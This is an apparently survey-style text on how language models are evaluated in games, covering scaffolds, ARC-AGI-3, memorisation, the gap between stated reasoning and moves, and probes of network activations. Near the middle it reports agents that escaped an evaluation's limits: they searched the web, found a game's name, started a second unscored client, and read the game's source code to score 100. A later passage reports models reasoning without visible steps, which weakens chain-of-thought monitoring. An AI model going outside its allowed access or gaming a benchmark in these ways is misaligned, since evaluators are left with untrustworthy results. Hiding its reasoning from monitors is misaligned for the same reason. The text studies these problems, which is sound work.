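The scaffold also has a memory, where the model stores notes on what it has learned. The software shows the model relevant notes on later turns. In one game, the model checked its code against twenty earlier screens and then completed all six levels with close to the best possible score.

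Furgale and colleagues tested parts of this design with the older GPT-5.5. The full scaffold scored 50.2%. It scored 38.4% with plain text files instead of the memory system, and 41.7% with the memory system but different instructions, based on testing hypotheses. Each version played each game once. Both altered versions kept most of the full scaffold's score, so much of that score probably depended on what all three versions shared, such as the ability to run code.

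The model wrote the simulators itself, since the instructions contained no rules for any particular game, but a program searched through the possible moves. The 85.1% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could infer the rules of new games, but not that it could plan its moves without software. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

A scaffold that raises a model's score on one game may not help on another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that harnesses built around known games don't carry over to unknown ones. But neither game was among the three that the harness builders had been given, so the example is better evidence that the gains are uneven than that they never carry over. Adding tools can also lower performance. ARC Prize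 reports that Tufa Labs, a winner in its 2026 competition, found that hand-made tools hurt its model and that letting it improvise worked better.

Results for single games can also vary a lot between scaffold configurations and between runs. *When the harness decides success* (2026) compares several configurations on the same games. On one game, the score was 5% in one configuration and 100% in three others. On another, three runs of the same configuration scored 29%, 71% and 18%, although errors cut two of them short.

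### Switching parts of a scaffold on and off

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on six well-known video games, including Tetris, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the number puzzle 2048. They designed a scaffold whose parts can be switched on and off separately. Its perception module replaces the picture of the game with text, such as a list of where the boxes and walls are. Its memory module shows the model its recent moves and written lessons from them.

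Without the scaffold, 60% of the runs beat a player that moves at random, according to *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. With it, 86.7% did. The effect of each module depended on the game:

| Game and model | No modules | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
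| 2048, o4-mini | 98 | 115 | 117 | 121 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70 | 107 | 73 | 107 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini and Gemini scored much higher when they could read the position as text, while memory alone did not help. Their low scores without the text came largely from misreading the picture, much as models that misread a chess position make illegal moves. GPT-4o scored zero even with a correct description.

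In 2048, memory raised GPT-4o's score by more than half, but only to about the level of random play, which scores 100. The lessons in the memory module came from o3, a stronger model, so part of the improvement may be due to o3. A scaffold can reveal an ability that a bad interface had hidden or supply one that the model lacks, and the two can't be told apart from the total score.

Agents can also use memory to apply lessons from one game to the next. Rada and Lisý built an agent that reviews each of its moves after a game and regularly turns the reviews into about twenty general rules. After 100 practice games of tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 nano drew 87% of its games against the perfect opponent, compared with 82% when it used a simpler memory that stored past moves with the final result. In three other games, however, *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found that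 the gains of agents with memory were often noisy and temporary, while people shifted fairly steadily from short-sighted moves to better strategy.

### New levels, public games and leaks

Testers can also keep a game's rules and make new levels. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a description language that can generate unlimited small arcade games and levels. The model gets the rules in plain English, so it doesn't have to discover them. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its attempts at generated Sokoban levels but only 4% at levels from an established human-designed collection. The established levels need longer plans, which seems to have mattered more than any familiarity with them. If the model had mainly been recalling solutions, it should have done better on those levels.

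Hu and colleagues tested whether models had memorised two of their games. They shuffled pictures from the first level of Super Mario Bros and asked models to put them in order. A few models did moderately well, but they were not consistently the best players. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom game with a fixed script, models whose output more closely resembled fan-published transcripts also tended to score higher. That link disappeared after Hu and colleagues masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason, so memorisation had probably raised scores in the original version.

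They did not run such checks on the other four games, because these have too many possible positions for a model to have memorised. A model could still have memorised general advice, such as keeping the largest tile in a corner in 2048.

The public games of ARC-AGI-3 have a similar weakness, because anyone can play them, study them and adjust a scaffold until it works. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. ARC Prize also made the public games easier than the private ones and deliberately different from them. Developers can report their own results on the public games to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but ARC Prize does not normally verify them.

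GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% and 85.1% both come from the public games, so the difference between public and private games does not explain the gap. Neither figure can be compared with the official scores, however. The model also came out after the public games did. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes hiding the games' names and all mentions of ARC from the agent for this reason. In an earlier version of that system, an agent could find a game's real name, search the web or start a second, unscored copy of the game client. Furgale and colleagues also hid the names and blocked internet access, and they found no leaks when they audited the run.

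A public game also stops being new once somebody writes down how it works. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96% using manuals that the first agent had written. Its score is evidence of its ability to follow a manual, not to discover the rules.

*Kepler* (2026), a paper on agents that build models of ARC-AGI-3 games, describes another case, in which an agent found the rules by reading all 2,172 lines of the game's source code in its working folder and got a perfect score of 100. The developers had already presented the run as their main evidence that the harness worked, and had to declare it void. They moved the game files out of the agents' folders, but agents with access to the rest of the computer could still open them. An audit now checks for such access before results are released,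 but it can only find what the software has recorded.

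## Scored moves, written reasoning and internal activity

The agent that read its game's source code got a perfect score, which another agent could have earned by working out the rules. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to examine how a model arrives at its moves. They can make it answer smaller questions before each move, study the text it writes, or measure the activity inside its network.

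### Questions with computable answers

In *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), 17 models played each other at eight games, including Othello, Pong, Connect Four and poker. Before every move, the model had to answer two or three questions about the position, and a program computed the right answers. In tic-tac-toe, the model had to identify which squares would complete a line for itself and which would complete one for its opponent.

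Suppose X holds the top-left corner and the centre, O holds the top-middle square, and it is O's turn. O has no winning move, but X threatens to complete a line in the bottom-right corner. The right answers are therefore "none" and "bottom right", and O has to take that corner. A model can get the step right and the move wrong by naming the threat and then playing elsewhere, or do the reverse by overlooking the threat but happening to take the corner.

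In a real game, Llama-3.1-70B chose a corner and wrote that this gave X no immediate chance to win, although X could win in another corner. When the prompt included the questions, the model identified that other corner as a winning move for either side and won the game.

The step score is a model's average score on a game's questions, from 0 to 1. When a question has the same answer in most positions, Lin, Roberts and colleagues use the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the real threats and reports few false ones. The outcome score runs from −1 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game. In poker, it depends on the chips won or lost.

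GPT-4o came first on both measures, with averages of 0.52 for steps and 0.42 for outcomes. Across the 17 models, the two averages have a correlation of about 0.92, calculated from the published scores. This does not prove that the steps produced the moves, because a stronger model would probably do better at both anyway. Scores for single games show how far the two can diverge:

| Model and game | Step score | Outcome score |
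|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Pong | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pong | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Pong | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o, poker | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Gemini-Pro, poker | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Nemo, poker | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, poker | 0.68 | −0.19 |

Lin, Roberts and colleagues explain some of the cases where a model won a game after wrong answers or lost one after right answers, but they do not count them. In Pong, Claude predicted the ball's position almost perfectly but used a bad strategy, always trying to centre its paddle on that point. The game skips frames, so exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball.

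They do not discuss Gemini-Pro, which had the third-best poker result despite getting nearly all the questions about its cards wrong. It may have benefited from reckless opponents. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet aggressively and lost all its chips.

A step score can also be low because answers are missing. In a later Connect Four contest, DeepSeek-R1 tied 8–8 with OpenAI's o1-preview, but its step score was only 0.18, compared with 0.85 for o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to state its results in the required form. The rate of "perfect games" in Mastermind avoids this problem because it scores a step through the guess itself, but it covers only the point at which one possible code remains.

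The questions may also change how a model plays. GPT-4o won 18 of 20 tic-tac-toe games and lost two against a copy of itself that had to give its move without writing out any reasoning. The prompt with the questions also contained strategy advice, so the result can't be attributed to the questions alone.

### What a hint establishes in Hanabi

A program can score a model's steps only if it is clear what counts as evidence. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the literal content of a hint is only part of the evidence. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 to 5. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Players lose one of their three shared lives when they play a card that does not fit.

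Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate the risk of each play from what the hints literally establish and which cards the player can see. In their example, the hints have established that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The deck has two copies of every 2, 3 and 4 and one of every 5. Leaving out the copies in view gives:

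| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red copies unseen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue copies unseen | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The card is equally likely to be any of these eight copies. One red 2 and two blue 4s would fit, so the play has a literal risk of 5/8. A player who considers only the literal content of the hints should usually avoid this play.

Experienced players often make such plays and succeed. In 425 games between people on a public website, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than their literal risk predicted. Always choosing the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards the players chose failed 5.3% of the time.

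Their advantage came from conventions, or at least from information in their partners' choice of hints. For example, two players may agree that a hint about a single card means "play this now". The receiver can then infer that the card is playable, although the hint gives only its colour. This inference relies on a premise about the partner as well as on the rules of the game. A test that credited only deductions from the literal content of hints would count many good plays as mistakes.

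Fukushima and colleagues prove that the difference between predicted and actual failures tends towards zero if the deck is fairly shuffled, the partner's choices convey only their literal content, and the player uses only the record of the game. A positive difference is therefore evidence that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. It does not prove that the player understood a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards will also produce a positive difference.

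Other games in the study also provide evidence that the partner matters. When people played with three different programs, the literal risk of their plays was similar, at 38% to 41%. But the plays failed 14.4% of the time with the program whose hints suited people best and 34.4% of the time with the program that did not choose hints by reasoning about intent. Pairs of simple programs had a difference of −0.6 points, mostly because they played only cards that were certain to fit.

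No language models took part, so these figures don't measure how well chatbots cooperate. The method could still help testers identify why a model fails in Hanabi. A model that plays cards with a high literal risk and often loses lives has a different problem from one that plays only safe cards and ignores its partner's suggestions.

### Sorting explanations by keyword

Most games have no program that can check each step, so researchers also study the explanations that models write. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) sorts these explanations by keyword. The word "corner" marks an explanation as positional, "block" or "prevent" as blocking, "fork" as winning logic, "best move" as a rule of thumb, and "guess" as unjustified.

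Researchers found that in tic-tac-toe the explanations of two small Llama models shifted towards blocking late in the game, and concluded that models adapt their reasoning as a game develops. Good play should produce this shift, since threats appear only after a few moves, but so could a model that chose squares at random and then wrote a plausible comment.

Keywords are also a crude guide to a sentence's meaning. "I take the corner to stop the opponent's winning move" contains words from four categories. "There is nothing to block" contains the keyword for blocking, though it gives a reason not to block.

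Even a perfect classification would not show that the stated reason produced the move. The prompt asks for the reasoning before the move, so the text can influence the choice, but the model might have made the same choice without it. Similarly, a model that names tic-tac-toe in its written reasoning about a disguised game may not have used that recognition to choose its move. Researchers can check whether the move follows from the text, or change the text and see whether the move changes.

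### Right answers followed by wrong moves

A model's move sometimes plainly contradicts its written reasoning. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this in a game where the player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs. They told the open model Gemma2 27B to use a standard rule called UCB. Under this rule, the player should press the button with the highest score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often.

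The model played 64 games of 50 presses each. Its written reasoning identified the right button in 87% of cases. When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but either way the model usually did not follow its own calculation.

By the study's definitions, the best button overall can differ from the best one already tried only if some button is still untried. Most of the mismatches were therefore failures to try something new. When a program made the model try every button at the start, the model's results came close to UCB's.

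A similar test in *PaperGuide* (2026) gave a less striking result for a smaller model. Given three options, Qwen 2.5-7B identified the best one in only 13.7% of its written reasoning, and then chose it in 41.6% of those cases. Random choice would have been right a third of the time. After extra training, the model identified the best option in 16.5% of its reasoning and chose it in 50.3% of those cases. Both versions mostly failed to identify the best option in the first place, so following their reasoning more consistently could help them only a little.

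*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model, made most of its errors by failing to act correctly on what it knew. Some systems failed to combine facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next goal. In a text simulation of household tasks, a model called JEV read the situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next goal raised its score by 16 points, and no amount of additional facts had the same effect. In a game, this would be a problem with strategy rather than inference.

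Training can improve play where the gap exists. Schmied and colleagues had the smallest Gemma2 model, with 2 billion parameters, write out its reasoning and then rewarded it for good results. In tic-tac-toe, its average result against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means winning every game. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing on average. These scores do not show whether the model learned to analyse positions better or to act on its analysis more reliably.

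### Changing the text to see whether the move changes

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the influence of written reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. On every turn the model saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, so each turn was effectively a fixed state.

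The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. On average it changed its choice six times before settling, but half the time it had settled by the middle of the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning eventually announced a choice, the model had almost always settled on it earlier, typically 523 tokens before the announcement. A sentence such as "so I should go left" may therefore report a choice the model would have made anyway.

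The earlier written reasoning did affect the model's choice, however. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the direction that went with the reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the direction it had originally chosen for the grid.

They also inserted a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the model's choice every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and still did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was above 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in less than 10% of cases. This is good evidence that written text can control a move, but it doesn't show that the model follows arguments, because the inserted sentence was only an assertion.

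Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately whether that direction was blocked, correctly said yes. Three examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a model can answer a question about a position correctly and still make a bad move from it.

### Inference without written steps

A model that writes nothing before its move may still have worked something out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For earlier models, the figure was at most about six minutes.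 Both times estimate the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took.

These were mathematics problems, and the same models might do better or worse at games. Still, the result means we can't safely assume that a model didn't make an inference just because it didn't write it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some changes to their architecture also improve it. Written reasoning may therefore become a less complete record of how models choose their moves.

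Writing out their reasoning still helps many models. The two larger Gemma2 models tried about 65% of the ten buttons available when they wrote out their reasoning and 25% when they did not. But both are much older and smaller than GPT-6 Astra.

### Reading a position from the network

Researchers can also look for inference in the network itself. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network changes. A probe is a small, separate program that predicts a fact about the game position from these numbers. Researchers record the activations for many game positions, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

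The best-known early example used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip those they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. A probe could still classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white, with an error rate of about 2%.

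A powerful probe might compute the board position on its own from traces of the moves in the activations. Simpler probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, at first did much worse. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later got simple probes to work by training them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of whether it was black. This makes it more likely that the network, rather than the probe, had computed the board position.

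A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. Researchers can test this with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and observe the effect. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until the probe read a different colour on one square. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board and the model could not have memorised it. The network was therefore using its record of the board to predict moves.

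In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero's network, without the engine's usual search through many continuations. In positions with a single clear line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also replaced the network's activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly different position. Replacing the activations for the square of a future move often damaged the choice of the current move far more than replacing those for other squares. In such positions, the network seems to use information about later moves when it chooses the next one.

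Both are specialised networks, so the results do not show that a general chatbot represents a board in the same way. Okcu and colleagues used probes on gpt-oss-20b, and tested them on game states that the probes had not encountered in training:

| Fact about the game state | Probe correct before reasoning | Probe correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model holds the key | 100% | 90% |
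| Whether the door is open | 100% | 89% |
| Exact location | 35% | 13% |
| Location to within one step | 96% | 61% |

The prompt states whether the model has the key, which makes the perfect score for the key less impressive. Location is a better test, because a random guess among the 39 possible squares would be exactly right less than 3% of the time. The probes read only the last three tokens before the move, and the model could still refer back to the grid in the prompt, so the lower figures after reasoning do not mean that it had forgotten where it was.

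Okcu and colleagues estimate that the model's moves nevertheless fitted its decoded location and apparent goals better after reasoning. That estimate is weak because it relies on a second program that infers the model's goals from its moves. Before reasoning, this program predicted just 29% of moves in new states, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

They found that a probe could predict how settled the model's choice was from activations near the end of its reasoning, but changing those activations had little effect on the model's moves. Pushing them towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size. Replacing the whole set of activations with the set from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

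The model may still have used the information. The probe measured how settled the choice was, while the interventions tried to change which direction the model chose, and the network may store the two differently. The model could also recover the original choice from text the researchers had left unchanged. Editing the written reasoning changed the move much more effectively.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons why a model that answers questions correctly may still act badly. It may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless asked, or it may represent the right information but not use it to choose actions. The book proposes using Hanabi to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would change a model's internal representation of its partner's beliefs mid-game, then see whether the model plays a different card.
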